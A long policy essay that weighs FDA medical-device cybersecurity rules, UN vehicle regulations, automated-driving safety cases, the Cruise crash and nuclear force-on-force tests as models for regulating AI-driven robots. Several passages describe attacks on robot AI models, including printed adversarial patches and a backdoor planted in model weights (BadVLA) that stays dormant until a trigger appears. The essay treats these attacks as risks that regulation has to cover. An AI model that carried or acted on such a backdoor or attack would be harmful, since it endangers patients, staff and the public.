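A list of components doesn't show whether a flaw in one of them endangers the finished product, so the maker also identifies all known vulnerabilities. For each one, the maker explains how it was discovered, assesses its effect on safety and security, and describes the protection against it. A VEX statement can record part of this assessment. The FDA's advice is stricter for vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of those that attackers are already exploiting. It advises makers to design these out of the device.

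This works less well for a robot's AI model. Section 524B lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components, and neither the statute nor the guidance mentions model weights or training data. The delivery robot's SBOM could name every networking library and omit the public VLA the maker started from. The maker could also argue that a printed-patch attack on that VLA is a research result rather than a "known vulnerability" of the product. A regime for embodied AI would have to explicitly require makers to list the base model as a component and to treat published attacks on it as known weaknesses they must address.

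### Architecture views and harm to many patients

An architecture view is a diagram with an explanation of how one aspect of the system works. The FDA recommends at least four types:

- The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to, including cloud services and the hospital's network.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the system prevents or responds to an attack that could hurt several patients at once.
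- The updatability and patchability view follows a software update from the maker's server to the device.
- Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, in states such as start-up, standby and treatment.

The multi-patient view covers harm to many patients at once, which tests on single devices can easily miss. In the FDA's example, all the bedside monitors on one network restart together. If one monitor restarts, a nurse can watch that patient, but the ward doesn't have enough staff to watch everyone. The maker of the delivery robot could use the same view to explain what happens if all forty robots stop in corridors at the same moment, or all install the same corrupted weights.

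For each communication path in the views, the maker should describe the protocol, the access controls and the intended behaviour if the connection breaks. It should also explain how every password and key is created, stored and distributed. The agency advises against using the same password on every device, and wants designs in which an attacker with complete control of one device can't learn the keys of others.

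A reviewer given accurate architecture views would have seen Unitree's shared Bluetooth key and default password, both of which conflict with this advice. The reviewer probably would not have seen that Unitree's cloud service lacked an ownership check.

### Tests on the device itself

The FDA sorts security testing into four groups. Makers check that the device meets each security requirement and that each protection stops its intended threat. They then look for vulnerabilities with methods such as fuzz testing, which feeds the device malformed or unexpected data, and searches for passwords written into the code. They also examine the attack surface and test whether an attacker could chain several small flaws into one serious attack. Testing for chained attacks adds coverage because VEX guidance excludes some of them. Finally, penetration testers try to break into the device.

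The penetration-test report should contain five things:

- the testers' independence and technical expertise
- the scope of the test
- its duration
- the methods
- the results, findings and observations

Testers count as independent if they are separate from the developers who designed the device. An internal team can qualify, but the FDA notes that a maker may sometimes need outside testers. If it uses them, it should submit their original report, which prevents it from submitting only a favourable summary. The maker must also explain any decision not to fix a finding or to fix it later. For later fixes, it should say when they will come and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive them.

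This list is sensible for ordinary software. Duration is particularly useful, because "no serious findings" is stronger evidence after six weeks of testing than after two days. But the five elements don't explicitly include what the testers knew about the defences, whether they adapted their attacks to them, or how often an attack succeeded over repeated attempts. One successful login with a default password is usually enough to establish that flaw, but an adversarial patch that diverts a robot in 2% of runs needs a count and a description of the conditions.

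The guidance also uses "robustness" in a narrower sense than research on robot models does, listing it under tests of misuse and malformed input. A camera image of a hostile pattern printed and taped to a wall is well formed, and a robot can verify that the image came from its own camera without detecting the attack. The FDA similarly notes that cryptographic checks can confirm that nobody altered the data, but not that the data are valid.

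Whether the file covers the camera attack therefore depends on the threat model. If the model includes a visitor who holds a colour printout in front of the robot, the maker should test the protection against that attack. If it includes only network attackers, the maker could run all the listed types of test without trying a printout.

### What the hospital receives

The hospital gets a different set of information than the regulator does. The FDA suggests that the labelling include, among other items, the SBOM, instructions for a secure set-up, a description of the security logs, the date when support ends, and a list of network ports with the approved destinations for data. A list of ports and destinations would have been useful to owners of the Unitree G1, which sent status reports without notifying them.

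The suggested list doesn't include the threat model or the penetration-test report. A hospital can therefore learn what the device contains and where it should send data, but mostly relies on the FDA to judge the quality of the tests. This is reasonable when a competent agency has read the reports, but it would be a poor arrangement for the delivery robot if no agency had.

Makers can also use labelling to shift work onto the hospital, for example by telling it to put a device behind a firewall. The FDA accepts this only when the maker has explained the relevant risks, and suggests including such tasks in usability testing to check whether the intended users can do them. Ward nurses can't be expected to inspect every poster for adversarial patterns, though a hospital's network team can probably configure a firewall.

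### Repairs after sale

The update plan lists the people responsible, the sources they monitor for new vulnerabilities, how often they retest the device, and how quickly the maker can develop and deliver a patch. The plan must also include coordinated disclosure, so researchers should have somewhere to report a flaw, which Unitree lacked in early 2025.

Section 524B requires makers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify. They must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The section sets no deadline in days for either. The FDA says a connected surgical robot may need a shorter update cycle than a connected thermometer because an attack on the robot could do far more harm, but it adds that an attacker might also use the thermometer to reach something more dangerous.

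A 2017 pacemaker correction shows why the method of delivering updates matters. In August, the FDA announced new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States sold by Abbott, which had recently bought their original maker, St. Jude Medical. Without it, someone within radio range could use commercially available equipment to drain a pacemaker's battery or change its pacing. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack. The new firmware required authorisation from any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker, but patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes.

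Today's file would probably have revealed the problem before sale. In the security use case view for programming the implant, the manufacturer would have had to explain how the pacemaker recognised a legitimate programmer, which would have given a penetration tester an obvious first target. The update view would have shown that every repair needed a clinic visit, but it wouldn't have removed that need. Nor could the file have caught a flaw in the authorisation method that nobody yet knew how to exploit. A file required only for new submissions would also have come too late for pacemakers already implanted. Section 524B leaves the FDA's other powers over such devices intact.

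### Whether the file makes devices safer

The FDA expects its recommendations to improve the safety and effectiveness of devices. The guidance supports this with reasons and examples, but gives no figures on how many submissions fall short on security, how much the file costs, how long it delays a product, or whether devices with a file suffer fewer successful attacks. The case for copying it therefore rests on the quality of the questions manufacturers answer in the file.

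The agency does ask makers to collect figures that could help answer some of this. They should track the share of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from a patch's release to its installation on devices in use. The last figure would have been revealing for the pacemakers. Makers should report these figures in later submissions and in the annual reports required for some high-risk devices, but the guidance doesn't ask makers to publish them.

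Even if patching figures were public, they would need careful interpretation. A maker that looks harder for vulnerabilities will find more of them, so its patching record may look worse for a while than that of a maker that doesn't look. Comparing devices from before and after March 2023 would help, but the two groups also differ in age, connectivity and how much attention researchers give them.

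### How the FDA treats AI

The cybersecurity guidance barely mentions artificial intelligence. The FDA states only that its general security objectives, such as authenticity, availability and timely patching, may apply to devices containing AI.

The FDA published its more specific guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in January 2025, but it was still a draft in July 2026 and labeled "not for implementation". The FDA wants the final version to recommend what makers should submit about AI functions and how they should manage them throughout a device's life. It put that version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as guidance it will publish "as resources permit". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI and surgical robots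 are among the priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The gap matters most when a model changes. When a modified device needs a new submission, the amount of security documentation depends on whether the change is likely to affect cybersecurity. New encryption or a new wireless connection probably would, so the maker needs the full documentation. The FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include a different sterilisation method and "a change to an algorithm" that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. For changes like these, the maker only has to refer to its earlier plan, supply the SBOM, and report any critical vulnerabilities and recent repairs.

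This rule is reasonable for a corrected dosage formula, but it can fail badly for a neural network. The attacker in *BadVLA* changed only the models' weights, and the altered models still performed normally until a trigger appeared. Retraining the delivery robot for version 4.3 could likewise leave every connection unchanged but alter its resistance to patches. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns for any type of change the maker proposes, so a reviewer could still ask for more. A rule for embodied AI should require new attack tests after retraining unless the maker can show that they are unnecessary.

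### Approving model updates in advance

Makers may also want to retrain a model more often than regulators can review it. According to National Law Review, AI software may need repeated adjustment by design. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which it explains in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan with the original submission. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each.

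Suppose the delivery robot were a medical device and its maker wanted to add pictures of new hospitals to the training data every three months. A plan could allow this if the robot still reached the right room in at least 97% of ordinary deliveries. That condition alone would be dangerous, because a model that had a backdoor or was easier to mislead could meet it. The plan should also require testers to repeat the wall-note and patch trials with new attacks, set a limit for each result, and keep the old weights in case the new ones fail.

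Advance approval suits routine retraining better than emergency repairs, because nobody can specify the correct defence against an attack that has not been invented yet. The plan could still specify the tests that any emergency update must pass, which would save time when a new attack appears.

The FDA has also begun to consider systems whose outputs are too varied to test exhaustively. On 18 August, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October.

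According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, risk would depend on how independently the device acts and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Evaluation would resemble the way hospitals assess human clinicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation under realistic conditions. Systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own would have to demonstrate additional skills.

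The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring after it. This could be a fair exchange for software that drafts reports for a doctor, who may catch a mistake. It is harder to justify for a machine that can knock over a patient before anyone reads the monitoring data. Benchmark tests also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks unless they include attacks. If the FDA adopts this approach, it would make sense to accept more uncertainty about the quality of the robot's work, but not about its brake and emergency stop.

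### A hospital robot that isn't a medical device

These duties may not apply to the delivery robot at all. FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023) points out that a product outside the legal definition of a device isn't subject to the Act. The definition depends largely on whether the product is intended to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the body in some other way. A robot that carries meals, samples and medicines probably falls outside it. The same robot with the same VLA could well fall within it if the maker sold it to help patients out of bed, though the danger in the corridor would be much the same.

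The robot could still appear in other companies' files. The FDA asks device makers to consider the hospital network and the other equipment on it, and warns that someone could hack a product that isn't a medical device and use it to harm patients. The maker of an infusion pump on the same ward should therefore plan for a hijacked delivery robot that sends the pump hostile messages. The pump's file would have to show that the pump can handle those messages, but the robot's maker would not have to show the FDA that the robot is hard to hijack.

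A hospital could close part of this gap by requiring an equivalent file in its purchase contract. Most of the items transfer with little change: the threat model, the component list, the architecture views, an independent penetration test and an update plan. The multi-patient view may be more useful for a fleet of moving machines than for monitors fixed beside beds.

However, the hospital would have to use a broader definition of harm than the FDA's. The guidance defines patient harm as injury to patients, but the robot could also injure a nurse, a cleaner or a visiting child. The agency generally doesn't count the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on safety, and leaves it to privacy law. The robot would carry cameras and microphones through the wards, so the contract should cover recordings explicitly.

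It should also ask for tests of physical attacks on the cameras, run with the robot's ordinary safeguards switched on, and for each attack's success rate. It should say who will judge the answers. The FDA has specialist reviewers and can keep an inadequate device off the market. A hospital's purchasing department can refuse to buy, but it may have no one who can tell a thorough penetration test from a superficial one, so it would probably need to pay an outside assessor to read the file.

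## Road vehicles: a list of known threats, and safety cases for automated driving

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through Uconnect, its internet-connected entertainment system. SecurityWeek reported that they could stop the engine and disable the brakes. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA), had released a software fix a few days before the researchers went public. It then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, reportedly under government pressure (Matthews, 2015, *Jeep Hack*).

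The recall was slow but eventually reached nearly all the vehicles. FCA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records repairs to 75% of them by spring 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017, which left about 19,000 unrepaired. FCA acknowledged in a letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that an intruder could have caused "a crash without warning".

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator had checked the Jeep's security before FCA sold it. Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the maker may sell cars of that design. The European Union, Japan and others apply a United Nations type-approval regulation for cybersecurity that dates from 2021.

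### A certificate for the maker and an approval for the vehicle

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires two separate decisions. An authority first assesses the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes and responsibilities through which the company finds and handles risks. The system must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It can withdraw the certificate earlier, and the manufacturer may then lose its existing vehicle approvals.

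The maker then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protections work. The application describes the relevant systems and their connections, the risks, the protections, the tests and their results. The maker can keep supporting material on its own premises if it lets the authority inspect it.

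The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to verify that the maker has installed the protections it documented. It doesn't have to repeat the maker's tests. It tests a sample of the risks, concentrating on those that the assessment rated high, and may work with the maker. The maker's own tests are the main check on whether the protections stop an attack, but the authority must refuse approval if those tests were not "appropriate and sufficient" or if it didn't receive enough information to judge.

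At least once a year, the maker reports what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirms that its protections still work. The authority can order repairs. The maker has a "reasonable timeframe" to repair a flaw rather than a fixed deadline, as under the US rules for medical devices.

Because countries recognise one another's approvals, a maker might apply wherever the examiners are most lenient. To counter this, the regulation requires authorities to share their methods and minimum standards at least 14 days before they grant their first approval, so that other authorities can object. The Italian transport ministry's methods document, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), has separate procedures for certifying the maker and approving the vehicle. A regime for robots would need a similar rule if a test accepted in one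 country were to count in another.

### From a listed threat to a test result

Annex 5 of the regulation lists 30 kinds of threat, with 67 examples, and pairs them with protections. The threats include a dishonest employee at the maker's data centre and a virus on a USB stick. A maker's risk assessment must cover all 30, so the maker has to consider how each known threat applies to the particular car being assessed.

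Example 4.1 is the spoofing of messages, including those from navigation satellites. Suppose a robotaxi maker wants approval for a car that uses satellite positioning, among other things, to work out which lane it is in. Someone at the roadside could transmit false signals that shift the car's estimate of its position by 30 metres. The details and results in the right-hand column are invented.

| Stage | What the regulation requires | For this car |
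|---|---|---|
| Threat | Consider example 4.1 | A false position could lead the car to expect a lane that isn't there |
| Protection | Verify that messages are authentic, or use something else that is adequate | The car compares the satellite position with its wheel sensors and its laser map |
| Maker's test | Test the protection and document the outcome | In a shielded hall, the car rejects the false position in 49 of 50 runs |
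| Authority's check | Read the documents; test a sample of protections on a vehicle | The tester confirms that the comparison is installed and switched on |
| After approval | Report at least yearly on attacks and on whether protections still work | The maker reports two suspected cases and a change to the software |

Applying the annex to the second row requires interpretation. Its standard protection against spoofing is to verify each message's authenticity and integrity, but many civilian satellite signals carry no proof of origin for a receiver to check. The regulation requires the maker to find another protection if a listed one isn't relevant or sufficient, and for some other kinds of falsified data, Annex 5 suggests comparing several sources.

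The third row records how this car performed against the threat, which a list of known attacks wouldn't show. But the measurement could be weak. One failure in 50 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. An attacker who knew about the comparison might shift the false position slowly enough that no single step looked suspicious, and the 50 runs may not have included such an attack. The regulation doesn't specify a number of trials, an acceptable failure rate, or what the testers should know about the defence.

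The authority might also choose not to test the spoofing protection if the maker had rated the risk as low. That would be a weakness, because the maker's rating would have influenced which of its claims the authority checked.

A similar list for robots could put the delivery robot's link to the hospital lifts through the same steps.

### What a fixed list leaves out

The list fits the Jeep case very well. It includes network ports left open by mistake, intruders who gain full control of a computer, and malicious messages on a car's internal network. It fits attacks on perception much less well. Two examples mention interference with sensors, one using a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, but none describes a printed pattern that misleads a camera. The list also doesn't mention training data or model weights. A backdoor planted by a contractor could come under "hardware or software, engineered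 to enable an attack". The suggested protection for that is to follow best practice in development, plus a general duty to manage risks from suppliers.

Some attacks need no electronics. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a traffic cone is hard to fit into that definition. A printed patch fits better because it exploits the software, but a maker could still argue that nobody had attacked a component.

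A list that changes only by international agreement also becomes outdated. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, shows three sets of amendments up to 2025. The 2022 set dealt with transitional rules, and the 2024 set improved the explanations and examples for spoofing. The annex also gives protections for three examples of physical data loss, numbered 30.1 to 30.3, that are missing from the main list of threats.

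Under the regulation, the list is a minimum. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", protect against every risk its own assessment identifies, and keep looking for new threats after sale. A manufacturer that had read the research on printed patches would therefore find it hard to justify leaving them out of a robotaxi's risk assessment.

The two duties aren't equally easy to enforce. An examiner can check the list and see that the maker forgot example 4.1. To object that an unlisted risk is missing, the examiner has to know about the risk and argue that it is relevant to the car. No assessment can be exhaustive. The list is still useful because a company can't plead ignorance of anything on it, but most of the important questions about learned models currently fall under the vaguer duty.

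Updates have a similar problem. Vehicles count as the same type if they share a designation and the essential features of their electronic architecture and outside connections. Retraining the driving model changes none of these. The maker must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, but whether it reports retraining depends on whether it regards new weights as such a modification. The FDA's treatment of "a change to an algorithm" leaves makers much the same discretion. Annex 5 could remove that discretion for vehicles with one sentence requiring makers to report retraining.

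### What a driving safety case has to argue

Because a car can be secure against intruders and still drive badly, regulators have turned to the safety case for automated driving. Automated driving is the most useful precedent because robotaxis are the form of embodied AI that the public encounters most often.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, sets out what such an argument should cover when no human driver is there to take over. The maker chooses its claims, and the standard sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate. It does have long lists of matters that the argument must either address or explain why they don't apply, including unusual road users, worn sensors, maintenance mistakes and behaviour after a crash. An assessor independent of the developers then examines the finished argument.

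Take the claim that a robotaxi won't make things worse after a collision. The argument might break this down as follows:

- The car detects every contact with a person.
- It works out where the person is, or treats the position as unknown.
- If the position is unknown, the car stays still.
- A member of staff sees the scene before the car moves again.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as trials with dummies for the first and records of response times for the last. Listing the claims this way also exposes assumptions. A maker that had considered only blocked traffic might instead have written "after a collision, the car pulls over to the side of the road", and a reviewer could ask what happens if somebody is under the car.

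UL 4600 also calls for the maker to keep checking the safety case's claims once the cars are on the road. Suppose one claim is that the car overlooks a person lying on the road in at most one of 10,000 encounters, but the fleet's records suggest three in 10,000. The claim is false even if no one has been hurt yet, and the maker should revise the argument or the car.

A company can't show that its automated cars are safe with road miles alone. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, all with equivalent software and in comparable conditions, to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Few software versions will stay in use for that many miles. Companies therefore combine simulation, track tests, road data and analysis in a safety case, and they have to explain why the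 combination is convincing.

Deliberate attacks have a smaller place in UL 4600, which treats security as something that can undermine safety and calls for a plan, but leaves the engineering to other standards. For cars, that would usually be ISO/SAE 21434, which maps closely onto Regulation No. 155, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The safety team may assume that the security file covers printed patches while the security team regards them as a perception problem, so someone has to be made responsible for them.

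### The rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first global rules on automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported this as an approval, but the binding part isn't in force. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted only if no more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

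The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems share a technical core. The UN Regulation will bind the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation, meant for a wider group that includes the United States and China, is a template that each country can turn into national law or ignore. Both apply to systems that do all of the driving under defined conditions, even if a person must take over when those conditions end (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

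The maker must have a safety management system and a safety case, show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and report on safety after sale. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely on these requirements more than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or further tests, and that makers must show that their simulations are credible. The GR00T robot model's success in one simulator and complete failure in another is a good reason to require this.

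Draft guidance would let each maker explain how it has determined and applied the concept of a "careful driver", and would not presume any approach better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). This is sensible while nobody knows the best method, but it will make two companies' safety cases hard to compare. The guidance was unfinished when the forum voted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes further restructuring planned for a meeting in September.

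The human benchmark works surprisingly well for some attacks. A patterned sticker that makes a camera misread a stop sign doesn't mislead a person, so a car that runs the sign has done worse than a careful driver. So has a car immobilised by a traffic cone on its bonnet, since a person would get out and remove it. But a careful driver would probably obey a convincing fake sign, so a car that did the same would meet the benchmark. That is too lenient for a fleet, because a flaw in a shared model can affect every car that uses it, whereas one fake sign fools only a few drivers.

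On 2 October, the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan would be as useful after a corrupted update as after an accidental bug.

National rules differ a good deal in how far they have got.

| Rules | Position | Accidents | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force | Not its subject | Main subject, though perception is barely covered |
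| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | In its objection period | Safety case required | General requirements for cybersecurity and updates |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Detailed rules still to come | Careful and competent driving required | Depends largely on those rules and on vehicle approval |
| California permits | In force, with a revision proposed in 2025 | Permits, test records and crash reports | Maker certifies that it meets industry standards |
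| US federal law | No safety rule specific to automated driving | Crash reports and recalls | Recalls, as with the Jeep; voluntary guidance |

Gardner expects the British government to follow the UN approach within the framework of the 2024 Act (*UN Automated Driving Regulation*, 2026). In July, the government still had to write the secondary legislation on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover a safety management system, criteria for judging the maker's safety concept, and reporting once vehicles are on the road (EUR-Lex).

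California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing automated vehicles and for using them commercially. An applicant must certify that its vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyberattacks. The DMV can accept this signed statement without seeing an attack report. The 2025 revision of the rules would add a safety case, which might give the DMV more to examine if it required the safety case to address attackers.

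The US federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed a voluntary programme in January 2025 under which companies would have their safety cases independently assessed. A year later it published the draft UN template for comment. No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. US regulators therefore still learn about many problems only after the cars are on the road, as they did with the Jeep, and depend on companies to report what happened.

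### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise later hired, found that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact. After a side impact, pulling out of traffic is often right. A safety case that included the claims about staying still after a collision would have made this scenario much easier to find in advance. No attacker was involved, but an attack would have led to the same evidence problem.

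Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise published in January 2024, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm found that Cruise's representatives intended to play the full video rather than describe the events, that a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV, however, said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, that it learned about the dragging from another agency, and that it received the complete recording only on 13 October.

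The two accounts disagree about what appeared on the screen, but both say that Cruise didn't mention the dragging. Cruise also kept giving journalists its first statement, which described how hard the car had braked but left out the dragging. Its early written reports to NHTSA left it out too, and a bad connection can't explain an omission from a written report.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024, the company agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred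 prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, and the DMV could impose that loss within three weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. A regulator that can only fine a company a year later has far less leverage over what the company tells it in the first week. It is unclear how much the concealment contributed to the closure, since General Motors also cited the cost of building up the business and growing competition.

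### A duty of candour

Cruise's written reports would have broken a rule against false statements. The rule would have worked less well for the meeting, where, according to Quinn Emanuel, the company offered true evidence and left the regulator to find the important part. A duty of candour goes further because it requires a company to volunteer facts it knows would matter to the regulator's decision and to say plainly why they matter.

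A robot maker could report the 15 wrong-room deliveries from the wall-note trial on page 900 of an appendix, and every page of the evidence package would still be accurate. Under a duty of candour, the maker would have to put that result at the front, in words that an official without access to the raw data can understand. The duty would also cover tests that the maker ran but left out. If a patch diverted the robot in the first three trials, and the maker then moved the patch and reported only the fourth, a reader of the package would have no way to know about the first three.

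Companies also have to stay candid after the first report. Early accounts of a crash or an attack are often wrong, and a regulator shouldn't punish an honest mistake. Cruise, however, left its account unchanged after its staff knew it was wrong. A workable rule would set a short deadline, starting when anyone responsible for safety learns of a material error, for the company to send a correction to everyone who received the original report, including the hospital or city where the machine operates.

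Regulation No. 155 goes some way towards making manufacturers disclose what they know about attacks. An authority must refuse approval if it lacks sufficient information, and manufacturers must report new attacks every year. But a yearly report is slow, and an authority can't easily notice when a manufacturer leaves out something the authority never knew existed. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act goes further. It makes it a crime for an authorised company to give false safety information or withhold information it should have provided, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Senior managers can also be liable. Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the authorisation system it depends on isn't operating.

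The strongest worry about such a duty is that companies would look less hard for flaws. A maker that must disclose every damaging result can avoid having any by not commissioning the test, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts if prosecutors might read them. Compulsory tests before sale, such as the wall-note trial, deal with the first problem, at least for attacks that are already known. The second calls for some restraint in the penalties. A company that promptly reports a flaw and repairs it should fare visibly better than one that waits, because otherwise lawyers would sensibly advise companies to wait.

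## Nuclear plants and aircraft: security evidence shown to the regulator but not to the public

A company can tell a regulator everything it knows about a product's weaknesses without telling the public. Owners of US nuclear power plants and makers of aircraft already work roughly this way. The nuclear rules also specify how strong an attacker to prepare for, which most other regimes leave largely to the company.

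### An attacker chosen by the regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this attacker the design basis threat. The term describes the people, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to withstand. The NRC has had such a description in its regulations since 1979 and reviews it regularly.

eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the public online edition of US federal regulations, outlines the attacks a nuclear plant must prepare for. One is a violent assault by one or more groups, possibly through several entry points at once. The attackers have military training, are willing to die, know which equipment to destroy and have help from an insider. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. The plant must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat and "a cyber attack".

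The outline doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs, and its entry on cyberattacks is only three words long. NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* explains that the agency sent plants additional cybersecurity requirements in separate orders and kept them out of the published regulations because they were sensitive. Much of the restricted material is "safeguards information", which is unclassified but can be seen only by authorised people.

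If every company must test against the same attacker, none can choose an easy one. In the invented ledger for the delivery robot, two people spent ten days looking for a printed patch that would divert it. A rival could hire one person for an afternoon and report the same clean result. If a regulator set the testers' time, tools and knowledge, a hospital could compare the two robots. The regulator could publish those conditions but keep the exact test patterns secret, so that makers couldn't just train their models to ignore those patterns.

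A plant must defend only against threats up to and including the design basis threat. If the NRC sets that threat too low, every plant can comply and still be vulnerable. A robot regulator would face the same risk, and it would have to update its assumed attacker often, since a model that withstands this year's adversarial patches may fail against next year's.

### Mock attacks on working plants

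The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks the site. It has held them since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and each plant now has an inspection every three years.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how an inspection worked in 2025. Inspectors first studied the guards' positions and played out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command, they then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses in the defence. Mock attackers then tried to reach and "destroy" enough equipment that the reactor core or the spent fuel would be damaged. Both sides used simulated weapons, while a second group of guards protected the plant.

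This evidence is unusually good because the testers knew the defence, adapted their attack to it and tried it on the whole working system. The NRC judges the result partly by "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the core or the spent fuel.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The plant carried out its approved defence successfully | 30 |
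| Marginal | The guards saved the complete target set, but only after the attackers had "destroyed" part of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant did not show that it could carry out its defence effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly made the result impossible to judge | 0 |

These 33 exercises came from 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Each inspection normally had two exercises, but bad weather stopped two exercises and a lapse in government funding stopped one. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

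The failure rate of 2 in 33 (6%) doesn't measure how often a real attack would succeed, because the inspectors chose scenarios to expose weaknesses and nobody knows how often a real attacker would be as strong as the mock one. The public report omits which plants failed and what went wrong. Congress receives more detail in a separate, non-public enclosure. All eight ineffective exercises led to findings of "very low" security significance. That rating is surprising for a plant that failed to show it could stop the benchmark attacker. There may be a good explanation, but an outsider can't check it.

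Force-on-force exercises mainly test guards, and NRC inspectors examine cybersecurity separately. The cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects that number to fall as plants' cybersecurity programmes mature.

### The same attacker, with easier tests

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to hand the exercises over to the plants (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The agency will run exercises until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, with plants already taking a larger part in writing the scenarios. After that, each plant will conduct a single exercise while the agency observes. (Safford's memo describes one exercise per inspection as current practice, but the report for 2025 gives two.) NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the revised inspection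 programme needs about half the previous resources and that the agency keeps the right to approve scenarios.

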